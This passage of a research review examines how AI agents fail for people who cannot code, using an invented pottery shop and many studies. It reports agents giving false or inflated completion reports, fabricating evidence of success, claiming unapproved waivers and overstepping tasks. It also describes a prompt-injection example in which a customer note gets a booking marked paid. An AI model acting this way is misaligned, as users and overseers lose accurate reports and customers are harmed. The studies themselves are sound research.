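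Some of this correlation may come from differences in whether raters had experienced the failures. Only one of the 14 people who rated exposure of information had experienced it, so the others had to imagine it. People who had not experienced a failure but found it plausible rated it 0.60 points more serious and 0.48 points harder to notice than people who had. These gaps are small compared with the range of average severity scores (1.83 to 4.24), so they probably don't explain the whole pattern.

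People who had experienced a failure were also more willing to delegate again, by 0.87 points. Mittal and colleagues relate this to a known effect in risk research, in which people give more weight to a danger they have read about than to one they have lived with. The choice of participants could have produced a similar result, because a sample of daily users excludes anyone who gave up on agents after a bad failure. The ratings also leave out failures that stayed hidden, since people could only report the ones they had noticed.

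### The remedies they chose

The most common long-term remedy was changing the instructions, which made up 36% of the remedies participants proposed. People tended to respond to autonomy failures by restricting what the agent could do without asking, and to misrepresentation and deceptive optimization by checking its work by hand. Those who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose restricting permissions, while those who had experienced one leaned towards new instructions and more checking. The preference for new instructions is slightly odd, since ignored instructions were the second largest category of complaint on Reddit. People who try to correct an agent in words can also end up in long loops of failed repairs.

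One participant, whose agent had overstepped its task, used Git to list every change, discarded them all and made the fix manually. After that, the participant stated the limits of each task explicitly and read the changes instead of trusting the agent's summary. The pottery shop's owner could also state limits, but she couldn't read the changes or write the fix, and she might not be able to discard the agent's work unless the product kept checkpoints. The participant rated the failure "slightly serious", which is reasonable for someone who can repair it in an afternoon. For the owner, the same failure might mean paying a programmer or abandoning the booking page.

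Of the 73 survey participants, 45% worked in software engineering and 32% in research. The survey is therefore good evidence that experienced users run into all 23 kinds of failure, but weak evidence about how serious the failures are for people who do not code, or what those people can do about them.

### Which failures researchers study

Mittal and colleagues also asked whether researchers are working on the failures that people encounter. For each category, AI agents searched the literature for seven signs of an organised field, such as a survey paper, a benchmark that other groups reuse or a regular workshop. They found 214 items, but only 20 covered an agent working for a person whose expectations it might fail to meet. The rest covered models or agents without such a person, or systems from before language models.

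The more participants had experienced a category of failure, the less mature the research on it tended to be (rho = −0.46). Eleven of the 17 people who rated unbounded or idle execution had experienced it, but the literature search found only three papers on preventing it. None of them were about agents working for a user, and they used different names for the problem, including "infinite agentic loop" and "semantic livelock". Exposure of information, which one of 14 participants had experienced, has an established field with its own benchmarks and workshop. The researchers note that this attention is deserved because a leak can do far more harm than a stalled job. They also caution that their search may have missed relevant papers.

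Aviation researchers have long studied "plan continuation error", in which a crew carries on with a plan after conditions have changed. The refund agent in one of the survey's scenarios does something similar. When a routine change of access keys stops its payment method from working, it edits the refund records directly, so the database shows refunds that customers have not received.

### Faults in the software that agents build

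The pottery shop's double booking is a fault in the product, so it would appear in MANDATE only if the agent had also claimed to have tested for it. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, studied faults of this kind by building more than 15 applications with five tools: Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit. They added features step by step, as a real user would, and wrote down everything that broke. In January 2026, they published nine patterns drawn from hundreds of failures.

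| Pattern | Example | What the app's user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation and interface mismatch | A calendar lists its days in one vertical line instead of a grid | The fault itself |
| State management | A user drags one task below another and the list ends up in the wrong order | The fault itself |
| Business logic | The app takes 10% off each item over $40 instead of off orders over $40 | A plausible total |
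| Data management | The code looks up a ticket with the wrong one of its two ID numbers | Missing or unchanged data |
| External services | A journal app calls an AI service with a made-up access key | A stock sentence in place of the summary |
| Security | An assistant answers ordinary users from a private codebase meant for administrators | A helpful answer |
| Repeated code | Two functions contain the same set-up code | Nothing |
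| Codebase awareness | The agent writes its own version of a routine that an existing library provides | Nothing |
| Error handling | The app records an error only in the developer console | A message that stays at "Generating…" |

DAPLab's *why vibe coding fails and how to fix it* (2026) identifies error handling and business logic as the most serious and common problems. The discount example helps explain why. The correct code and the faulty code both take $5 off a $50 vase, so a shop owner who tests the page with one vase sees the right price. Two $30 bowls should get $6 off, but the faulty code gives no discount because neither bowl costs more than $40. To catch the error, the owner would have to think of trying two cheap items and then work out the total herself.

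DAPLab traces many of these failures to a mismatch between the user, who describes what is on the screen, and the agent, which works on the code. Suppose the journal app's owner asks for a button that summarises an entry. The agent writes code that requests the summary and catches any error so that the app won't crash. When the request fails, the app keeps running, and the error goes to the developer console, a browser panel that most people never open. The owner can report only that the screen has been stuck on "Generating…" for a while. That description fits a slow connection, a missing access key and many other causes, so the agent has to guess which part of the code it refers to.

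The lab noted that agents, in turn, could not see the interface, which is why they struggled with requests to move a button or line things up. Its tests date from November 2025, and this limitation has since eased for agents that can take screenshots. But Tang and colleagues found that some agents did not take a screenshot even though they had the software for it. Screenshots also can't reveal faults that aren't visible on the screen.

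Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026), from the same lab, later repeated the exercise on a smaller scale with a different set of systems. In *FlowCheck*, they had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable each build four web apps in four scripted stages, and observed 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every system and every app. In an app for scheduling workshop speakers, speakers were limited to one slot each. When the researchers then asked for several speakers per slot, all three systems silently dropped the earlier rule. Lovable's version also lost the list of speakers whenever somebody reloaded the page. As an example of how such a fault can go unnoticed, Vir and colleagues describe a shop that displays "Discount applied!" after a customer enters a valid code but neither shows nor saves the lower price.

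In both Columbia studies, researchers who could read code built the apps and looked for faults. The studies show what these tools can produce, but not how often each pattern appears in apps made by people who do not code. They do suggest that such people would benefit from retesting old features after every new request. The speaker rule broke during a change to a different rule, so an owner who tested only the new feature would have seen it work and missed the broken rule.

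### People who are new to agents

Shome and colleagues asked 31 participants to use Operator or Manus, another general-purpose agent, for ordinary tasks that involved no programming by the user, such as planning a holiday or making slides. Although the researchers had picked tasks they knew to be doable, 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot.

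When this happened, Operator usually froze without an error message, and many participants did not realise that anything had failed. Some blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. One said, "I didn't realize it was failing", and attributed this to not knowing the platform. Another watched the agent "circling" because it lacked access to something it needed, and regretted not stepping in. On Reddit, these failures would count as idle execution.

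This makes it hard to interpret surveys that compare people with different levels of skill. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) finds that non-developers, novices and professionals report similar levels of difficulty with vibe coding. The groups may really have similar amounts of trouble, but their answers may also leave out some failures. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) includes undetected failures among its 12 failure modes, and a non-developer who blames her own computer for a frozen agent may not mention it in a survey about AI.

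## Why do so many failures go unnoticed?

Many failures give the user no sign at all, whereas the people who blamed their own computers for a frozen agent could see that something was slow. The daily users whom Mittal and colleagues surveyed expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice.

A failure can stay hidden because the agent misses its own error, because its report is wrong, or because the user's check cannot reveal the fault. The invented pottery shop could have all three problems. The email service accepts the booking confirmations but never delivers them, and the agent sees only "accepted" and continues. The agent opens 300 of the 412 order files but reports that it has gone through all of them. The owner tests the booking page with one booking, but the fault appears only with two. A more honest agent would help only with the order files, because its trace does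 not show that the emails failed and it never mentioned double bookings in its report.

### Errors the agent misses

An agent that fails a job usually makes the decisive mistake early in the run, but the first visible sign of trouble appears later. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs in which seven models, each in three different harnesses, attempted 89 command-line tasks. In the 1,184 runs that failed, annotators marked the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never got back on track, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median position of the decisive error was step 7, the point of no recovery was about step 12, and the first visible sign was about step 16.

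The median gap within a single run left only one step for a repair, though those figures seem to leave five. In 39% of runs the decisive error left no room for recovery, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing project folder. Its command to enter the folder failed without an error message, so GPT-5 continued as if it had worked and wrote every page in the wrong place. The first sign of the mistake came 21 steps later, at step 23, when Git reported that the current folder was not a project. That sign was visible only in the trace, so a site owner watching a progress message would have learned of it only if the agent had told her.

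Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a second model could catch failures as they happened. They gave it the opening part of a run and had it judge whether the run was already past recovery. It caught 18% of the runs that were past recovery when given only the task's name, and 29% when also given the requirements. For failures caused by a neglected requirement, adding the requirements raised the figure from 3% to 22%. So whoever watches an agent needs to know what the user asked for. The pottery shop's owner knows that better than anyone, but she can't read the agent's steps.

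In many failed runs, the agent had the information it needed. The most common cause, at 31%, was acting on an unchecked assumption. Error signals appeared about as often in failed runs as in successful ones, but the agent responded in time to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond better.

Websites can mislead an agent too. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes tests in which researchers interfered with the sites that agents were using. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to an online shop, received a forged success response, and declared the job finished without checking the order's status. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared completion in at least 99% of the altered runs, and between 54% and 85% of those runs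 had failed.

Undetected errors do more damage when the user keeps building on them. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten current agents on 73 software features, each developed in two to ten stages. Hidden tests checked the work after each stage, but the agent never saw the results. It received the next request, as it would from an owner who had noticed nothing wrong. The agents passed the first stage in 62.7% of runs, but the whole feature worked at the end in only 28.5%. The next stage's new behaviour worked 70.2% of the time after a stage that passed, compared with 22.6% after one that failed.

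In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Three language models judged this from the traces, and a researcher who labelled 60 of the stages without seeing their answers agreed with them on 56. Agents repaired the error in 34 of the 50 stages where they noticed it, so failing to notice was the main obstacle.

The failure rates may be a little higher than what the pottery shop's owner would see. In roughly a tenth of the failed stages, the hidden tests could not run because the agent's code did not match the required interface, for example because a function was missing or misnamed. Some of that software might still have worked for someone who only presses its buttons. This hardly affects the main result, and an owner who can say "the second booking should have failed" would supply the feedback that these agents lacked.

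### False completion reports

An agent can also have evidence of a problem in its trace and still report success. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions with developers against the agents' own records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). This doesn't mean 37% of the jobs failed, since a report can contain a wrong number even when the work is good.

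The researchers separately classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Often, much of what these reports said was true. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong copy of the project, so the change the user was waiting for had not arrived. The user noticed because a web page still showed the old conflict. Resolving such a problem took a median of three further messages from the user.

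*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested a kind of report that also matters to office workers. The researchers asked agents built on 12 models to review collections of files and report how they had done it. A file counted as read if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review (52.8%) or did not mention the gap (27.5%).

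The researchers had also planted faults in the files. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed 58% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 77%, but their users knew there was more to check. Smyth and colleagues warn against applying these rates to all agent work. They used large, scattered collections because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so a bookkeeper who asks for a summary of six invoices probably faces less risk than one who asks about six hundred.

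Training may be part of the explanation. If the person or program that grades a model sees only its final message, a report of partial work may score worse than a convincing false claim of complete work. Smyth and colleagues did not test this, but they note that OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3. Agents also seem to fabricate evidence in response to failure. In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent supported a claim of success with fabricated evidence, and 84% of this fabrication began at or after the point where the run could no longer recover.

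Agents falsely report success much less often in some settings than in others. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed customer-service conversations between agents and simulated customers. The agent falsely claimed success in 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, but in only 3% of the telecom failures. Telecom was the only setting where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that this check may explain the difference, but the telecom tasks also differed in other ways.

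A user who can't read a trace might ask another AI to check the report. Advani had five models judge whether the customer-service jobs were complete. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because confident closing messages misled them. Yang and colleagues had better results with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which compared each claim with the trace. It caught 60% of unfaithful claims when simply asked to find them, and 87% when given a structured procedure based on the known types of false claim. With that procedure, 91% of its alarms were correct. A product could run such a check for its users, but it would not help with undelivered emails, because a report can agree with a trace that contains no sign of the failure.

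### How a passing test can prove little

Agents often support their reports by citing passing tests. A test is a small program that runs part of the software and compares the result with an expected one. The agent may have written both the tests and the software, but to someone who can't read code, "1,217 of 1,221 tests passed" sounds like an independent inspection.

That figure comes from *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026), in which Claude Code rebuilt ten standard Linux tools from their documentation. One tool, `less`, displays long text files a screen at a time and has many optional settings. The rebuilt version accepted and stored eleven of these settings but never used them. The fault got through the tests and four rounds of review by AI agents. Some of the tests checked only that the program accepted a setting. In the pottery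 shop, a similar test would press "cancel" and pass if the message "Your booking is cancelled" appeared, even if the place in the class never became free.

Another tool, `make`, assembles finished programs from their source files. The version the agents wrote passed all their own tests and went through more than 20 rounds of review, but at first it could build little more than a simple program. The researchers discovered this by using it to build real software such as the Linux kernel, and the repairs took about another week. They also found that the agents' progress reports were often unreliable. Agents declared half-finished features complete and skipped others by claiming a waiver that nobody had approved.

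The study's main result was that the AI-written tools were typically as reliable as the human-written ones, and often more so, when researchers fed them random input to provoke crashes and endless loops. But experts had already supervised the work, compared the AI-written tools with the originals and tried them on real jobs. The pottery shop's owner could do only the last of these checks, by running a real booking from start to finish.

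A test can also contain the same misunderstanding as the software. If an agent takes "eight places" to mean eight bookings, it will probably write a test that expects the ninth booking to fail, and the test will pass. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed but the hidden tests failed. In 34 of them, the first expectation the software failed to meet was stated explicitly in the agent's instructions.

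In FeatureArc, 50.4% of all stages passed the hidden tests for new behaviour. The figure was 52.7% among stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, so a passing self-test was almost no evidence that the new behaviour worked. When their last test failed, agents blamed an unrelated or older problem in 321 of 367 stages, but they had checked this by running the test on the earlier code in only 23 of those 321.

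### What "done" is worth

An invented example shows how little a completion message can tell the user. Suppose the shop's owner delegates 100 tasks and the agent gets 80 of them right. It says "done" for all 80, and also for 18 of the 20 that it got wrong. She therefore hears "done" 98 times, and it is true 80 times:

80 / 98 ≈ 82%

Before reading any message, she could have expected a task to be right 80% of the time, so the word "done" adds less than two percentage points. It raises the odds that a task is right from 4 to 1 (80 against 20) to about 4.4 to 1 (80 against 18). This is an increase of only 1.1 times, because the agent says "done" almost as often when it has failed as when it has succeeded. The passing self-tests in FeatureArc raised the odds by about the same factor. The two messages that do not say "done" are much more useful, since both tasks are wrong.

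The reliability of "done" depends heavily on how often an agent reports it after failing, and this rate varies a great deal. *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots, reports false claims of success in 15% to 34% of failed attempts, depending on the system. If the owner's agent reported "done" after all 80 successes and 3 of its 20 failures, the message would be right in 80 of 83 cases, or 96%. If it did so after 7 of the 20 failures, the message would be right 92% of the time. For the website agents that nearly always reported completion on altered sites, "done" was right less than half the time.

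The owner can't easily work out this number from experience. Suppose she notices only 5 of the 18 failures that the agent reported as "done". She counts the other 13 as successes, so the agent seems to have been right in 93 of 98 cases, or about 95%, and she will reasonably trust it more than it deserves.

### Judging by eye

Most users check an agent's work by looking at it and deciding whether it seems right. This catches visible faults, such as a misaligned calendar, but works less well for a total that is plausible but wrong. It can't reveal an access rule that lets strangers read the customer database, because the page looks the same with or without that rule.

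Spreadsheets provide the longest record of how people without programming training judge software that they can't fully see. In an experiment in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008), people who built a spreadsheet alone estimated, on average, an 18% chance that they had made an error, but 86% of them had made one. They also thought that they were less likely to have made errors than other people working alone. The participants were students, but *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), a review of the research, found the same high confidence in field audits and surveys. In an experiment in *Spreadsheet Guardian* (2016), many people in the comparison groups were very sure of a spreadsheet they had just modified, though most of those spreadsheets were wrong.

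Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, links this to a century of research on human error. He argues that "error blindness" gives people mistaken ideas about how often they make errors and how hard those errors are to detect. The problem has persisted through several generations of spreadsheet software. *Kale* (2026), which describes a new spreadsheet system, notes that users may not realise how changing a sheet's structure affects its formulas.

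Warnings helped somewhat, but a warning can persuade people to check more carefully without giving them better information to work with. In a second experiment in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, a warning raised the share of people who got both of their spreadsheets right from 7% to 25%. This was a large improvement for one message, but three-quarters still had at least one spreadsheet wrong.

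These results don't transfer directly to agents. A spreadsheet's author chose the formulas and can click on a cell to read one. The pottery shop's owner is less able to check her booking page because she didn't write its code and can't read it. On the other hand, the students who underestimated their own errors trusted their own work more than other people's. People might therefore be more suspicious of an agent's work than of their own, though the agent's assurance that everything is in order may reduce that suspicion.

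Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports instead of looking for other evidence. It differs from overconfidence about one's own work, though the two can combine. Shafique and colleagues cite an experiment by Perry and others in which programmers wrote short programs with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. The participants could read code and were writing the programs themselves, so this is only indirect evidence about people who delegate the whole job.

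Evidence on how often users wrongly accept an agent's report is thinner. All the false claims that Yang and colleagues classified came from conversations in which a user had objected, so the data omit users who believed the report and moved on. Non-experts may well accept more false reports than developers because they have fewer ways to find a contradiction, but counting objections could not show this.

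Relying on the agent's report can sometimes make sense. If the owner needs ten minutes to check a task, checking all 98 would take more than 16 hours, and she would still miss the faults she can't see. She can reasonably skip the check for files she has copied elsewhere. For a page that takes customers' money, she would do better to spend the ten minutes trying to book the last place from two phones.

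## Which security faults stay hidden in software that seems to work?

Many security faults change nothing for people who use the software as intended. Booking the last place from two phones can reveal a double-booking fault because customers see its effects. But the owner of the invented pottery shop could take bookings for a year without learning that strangers can read her customers' phone numbers. The customers would bear most of the harm, though they never dealt with the agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a review of 695 documented incidents, found that some cases where agents worked with little supervision harmed people who had never used the agent.

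The booking page runs in each visitor's browser and requests information from a database on another computer. Its buttons send only a few kinds of request, such as listing the free places or saving a booking. But a stranger can send the database other requests without using the buttons, so the database needs its own rules for refusing them. When the owner tests the page, she sends only the ordinary requests, and she may be logged in to an account that can see everything. Her tests can show that permitted users have access, but not that the database refuses requests from anyone else.

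### Who may read the bookings

Authentication establishes who somebody is, for example with a password, and authorization determines what that person may do. A customer who logs in to the booking page has passed authentication, but authorization should still stop her from reading other customers' details.

Row-level security puts authorization rules in the database. In a booking app, each booking is one row in a table, and a rule might let customers read only rows belonging to their own accounts while the owner can read them all. If a rule is missing or wrong, the page may still look right because it requests only the rows it needs.

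An exposed secret is a password, or a key that works like one, in a place where strangers can read it. If the agent puts the key to the shop's email service in the page's code, every visitor's browser downloads it, and somebody could use it to send emails at the shop's expense. Some visible keys are harmless, however. Lovable's apps commonly use Supabase, a database service that provides a key meant to be public. Palmer (2025) explains in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that he first thought this key was the fault he had found, but the real problem was that the database lacked row-level security. An owner who finds a long string of characters in her page's code can't easily tell whether it is a secret key or a public one.

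### Three separate Lovable cases

On 20 March 2025, Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, found that a site built with Lovable let him read the email addresses of about 500 users. He and a colleague then scanned 1,645 projects from Lovable's showcase and found inadequate row-level security in 170 of them (10.3%). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys. Their script checked only home pages, so it would have missed faults behind a login. The showcase was not a random sample, so the share among all Lovable apps could be higher or lower.

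Palmer said that Lovable first told him there was no issue, according to *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025). In April, the company told users that sites built with its service were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", but suggested a human security review for sensitive data. Palmer published the fault on 29 May as CVE-2025-48757, an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Lovable acknowledged that its security was not yet good enough but disputes the entry. *CVE-2025-48757* (INCIBE, 2025), a copy of the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records the company's position that customers accept responsibility for protecting their own apps' data, but many of those customers could not have read the rules they were responsible for.

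In the second case, from February 2026, the researcher Taimur Khan found 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical, in one education app that Lovable had featured on its site. In the worst, the access logic was backwards, so the app blocked logged-in users and let in people who had not logged in. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that 18,697 user records were exposed, including 4,538 student accounts.

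The figure of 170 apps often cited alongside this case comes from Palmer's scan the year before. Khan cited that scan because he worried that similar mistakes were widespread. His own findings relate to one app, according to TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps*, which describes no malware despite its headline. An inverted check should be easier to notice than a missing one, since it also shuts out logged-in users. Neither article explains why nobody noticed this inverted check sooner.

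The Next Web reports, apparently based only on Khan's account, that Lovable closed his support ticket without responding. A Lovable spokesperson said that every project includes a free security scan before publishing and that developers decide whether to follow its recommendations.

The third case, in April 2026, was a fault in Lovable's own platform. Anyone with a free account could obtain the source code of other people's public projects, and sometimes the database passwords inside it. Lovable at first called the visibility of public projects intentional, then partly apologised. It says in *Our response to the april 2026 incident* that outside researchers had reported the problem from 22 February onwards, but that all the reports were closed before its security team saw them. It also explains that separate settings control who can visit a published app and who can see the project in the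 editor, including its code and the owner's chats with the agent. An owner who thought "public" meant only that customers could visit her site might have shared her code and chats too.

### How often working code is insecure

The three cases show how such faults arise, but researchers need controlled tests to measure how often they do. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 features from real Python projects. Human programmers had once written each feature insecurely and later fixed it. The researchers removed the feature, had an agent write it again, and ran separate tests to check whether it worked and whether the old weakness had returned. The agents received a general reminder to consider security, but no warning about the particular risk.

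The security company Endor Labs runs an extended version with 200 tasks and publishes the results in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports the September results, which exclude solutions that a model had memorised in training or copied from elsewhere. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tests six agents on 150 scenarios, each at three sizes of task, across seven programming languages. It describes only what the software should do, as a non-expert would. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) includes a small run of BaxBench, an older benchmark in which a model writes the server side of a whole application and testers then try to break in.

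| Test | Agent or model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, 2025 | SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Endor Labs, April 2026 | Cursor with GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Endor Labs, September 2026 | Claude Code with Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark, October 2026 | Six agents | 73.6% to 91.3% | 25.1% at best | 27% to 34% for the best agent |
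| BaxBench run, October 2026 | One model, no security reminder | 26 of 28 | 17 of 28 | 65% |

Agents have improved. When Endor Labs reran SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 in February 2026, 7.8% of its solutions both worked and were secure, compared with 37.4% for Fable 5.1 on the same benchmark. But more than half of Fable 5.1's working solutions were still insecure. Endor Labs sells security tools and benefits from low scores, though results were similar on the independent benchmark from October.

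These rates probably overstate the risk for an ordinary feature. Every SusVibes task is a feature that a human programmer once built with a security fault, so the tasks are more like building the shop's login than displaying its opening hours. The BaxBench result shows how much the rate depends on the choice of tasks, although a single run of 28 scenarios can't measure it precisely.

Asking the agent for secure code helps somewhat. In the SusVibes study, telling the agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid raised the share of working and secure solutions only from 11.8% to 15.1%. Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, had Claude Code build six web applications twice, once from an ordinary description and once with security requirements added. The number of confirmed faults fell from 51 to 24, and no severe ones remained in the second set. Claude Code built each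 version only once, so chance may account for some of the difference. An owner could easily paste in the same requirements without understanding them, but she should still expect some faults.

### Scans of apps that are already online

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited 200 online apps written almost entirely by Claude Code or Lovable. They found 1,186 vulnerabilities, about six per app, and 91.0% of the apps had at least one. They rated nearly two-thirds of the vulnerabilities critical or high in severity. Access control failures were prominent, and one healthcare platform exposed a large amount of customer information.

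This figure is much higher than the BaxBench result would suggest, partly because an app has many features. If each of ten features had an independent 20% chance of containing a fault, 89% of apps would have at least one. The audit covered only apps whose code was public, and many of their makers may have been programmers. So it is good evidence about agent-written software, but it doesn't show whether non-experts end up with more faults than other people who leave the code to an agent.

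A search for exposed data gives a much lower share. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. Some of the tools made apps public unless users changed a setting, so an employee could expose a company's records even if the agent's code had no flaws. The two percentages measure different things, because Deng and colleagues looked for exploitable weaknesses and Red Access looked for sensitive data that was already visible.

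### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

An agent can also cause a security failure without writing faulty code. In prompt injection, the agent reads text while doing a job and treats part of it as an instruction. The model receives the owner's request together with the results of its tool calls, and it has no fully reliable way to tell the owner's words from those someone else put in an email, file or web page.

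For example, the pottery shop's agent might read the notes customers leave on the booking form. One customer writes that the booking should count as paid, and the agent marks it as paid. The owner sees only a paid booking with no matching payment. She might blame a bug, a delay at the bank or her own mistake, and she has little reason to suspect the note. Rewording her request may not help, because the agent will read the same note next time.

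Sometimes a person can't see the instructions that a coding tool reads. The Next Web describes a demonstration in which Pillar Security hid instructions in configuration files read by the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The demonstration shows that the danger is real, but doesn't measure how often it affects people who run small shops. A scan of the booking page's code could miss the problem, since the page itself may be working correctly. Limiting what the agent can read and change would at least reduce the damage.

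### What scans and defaults catch

The simplest security scans check whether a protection exists. Lovable added one in April 2025, a month after Palmer's first report. Palmer said it checked only whether an app had any row-level security rule, which he argued gave users a false sense of security. Supabase has an advisor that reports missing rules. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) lists this advisor among the tools an agent can call, so the agent could run it without the owner's help.

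A non-expert can act on this kind of warning by passing it to the agent and running the scan again. But a rule that lets everyone read everything could also make the warning disappear. Judging whether a rule is right requires knowing who should see what. The pottery shop's owner knows that better than the agent does, but the warning is about database policies and roles, and she needs a question she can answer, such as "Can one customer see another customer's phone number?"

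More thorough scans use AI models to read the code, which can reveal faulty rules as well as missing ones, but they also raise many false alarms. Deng and colleagues ran four AI audits on each app and merged the duplicates, which left 2,125 suspected vulnerabilities. An AI agent and human experts then checked these and kept only 1,186, or 56%. An owner who received the unfiltered list could not tell which 44% to ignore, and asking the agent to fix harmless code might break something that works.

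AI scans miss real faults too. Vercel's *DeepsecBench* scores models on both the share of vulnerabilities they find and the share of their warnings that are correct. The top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 35.58, apparently out of 100. In Andročec's study, several automated scans missed the most severe fault, which only manual testing found. A clean scan therefore justifies some confidence, but not enough for a site that holds medical records. Neither Andročec nor Deng and colleagues studied the people who made the software, so their results don't show how well non-experts would handle even a correct warning.

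Secure defaults require less of users because they protect even those who have never heard of the setting. Lovable said it made projects private by default in December 2025, according to Enterprise Security Tech. But a change to Lovable's permissions in February 2026 caused a separate problem, so users still depend on the company to keep the default working. A private default also doesn't determine who should see which bookings once an owner opens her page to customers.

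Alex Stamos, the security chief at SentinelOne, told Albergotti that web apps should avoid giving visitors direct access to the database. The application should work out what each person may see and fetch only that. Albergotti compares this to delivering mail to people's homes instead of letting them into the post office to look for it. The code that makes these decisions can still be wrong, but a single forgotten database rule is less likely to expose everything.

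The pottery shop's owner can create two customer accounts and check whether either one shows the other's bookings. If it does, she has found a serious fault without reading any code. If it doesn't, the database may still answer requests that the page never sends, so she would need someone qualified to test it before storing anything sensitive. She could also leave phone numbers off the booking form so that they can't be exposed.

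## How do people who do not write code look for the cause of a failure?

Suppose the owner of the pottery shop learns about the double booking on Saturday, when two customers arrive for the same seat. She has to find out why it happened, or at least give the agent enough information to find out. Researchers studied people in a similar position twenty years ago, but those people could look at the program that had failed.

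### Debugging research before agents

End-user programmers write programs to get their own work done, as an accountant does with a spreadsheet. Ko, Myers and Aung (2004), in *Six Learning Barriers in End-User Programming Systems*, studied beginners who were learning Visual Basic and sorted the problems that stopped them into six barriers:

- **Design:** they don't know what they want the program to do.
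- **Selection:** they know what they want, but not which part of the language to use for it.
- **Coordination:** they know which parts to use, but not how to make them work together.
- **Use:** they have found the right part, but don't know how to use it.
- **Understanding:** the program does something unexpected, and they don't know why.
- **Information:** they have a guess about the cause, but no way to check it.

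An agent removes much of the selection, coordination and use barriers because it picks and combines the parts itself. The design, understanding and information barriers remain. The pottery shop's owner met the design barrier because she had no cancellation policy, and the understanding barrier when two customers ended up in one seat. She may suspect that the page checks for free places too early, but trying to confirm this brings her to the information barrier. That barrier is higher for her than it was for the beginners, who could read their own code and change a line to see what happened.

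In the same year, Ko and Myers presented the Whyline, a debugging tool for Alice, which teaches programming through 3D animation. Programmers usually debug by guessing a cause and then looking for evidence, so a wrong guess can waste hours. The Whyline let them start from the symptom. They chose a question from a menu about why something did or didn't happen on the screen, and the tool showed the chain of events behind it. In small user tests, it cut debugging time by a factor of nearly eight on comparable faults.

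Both findings depend on code the user could inspect. The Whyline's answers pointed to instructions the user had added, so she could recognise the faulty one and change it. The tool also worked out each answer from a recording of the program's run. The pottery shop's owner can ask an agent the same kind of question, such as "Why didn't the page refuse the second booking?", but the agent may answer with a likely explanation that it hasn't checked against any record.

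### Reprompting as the usual response

Reprompting means responding to a failure by sending the agent another message instead of examining the cause. *From Prompting to Verification*, the survey that found similar levels of reported difficulty among people with different skills, has the best available comparison of how often each group reprompts. The survey, conducted in February 2026 and published that May, compared 54 non-developers (no formal training or professional experience in programming), 54 novices (some tutorials, courses or small projects) and 54 professionals. Participants rated statements about their vibe coding from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

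| Statement, shortened | Non-developers (median) | Novices (median) | Professionals (median) | Statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I reprompt instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 | Non-developers above professionals |
| I sometimes give up because I can't understand the AI's code | 4 | 3 | 2 | Non-developers above both |
| I let the AI write most or all of the code | 4 | 3 | 3 | Non-developers above both |
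| I give the AI detailed context | 3 | 4 | 4 | Non-developers below both |
| I ask the AI to find or fix its own mistakes | 4 | 4 | 4 | None |
| I run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 | None |
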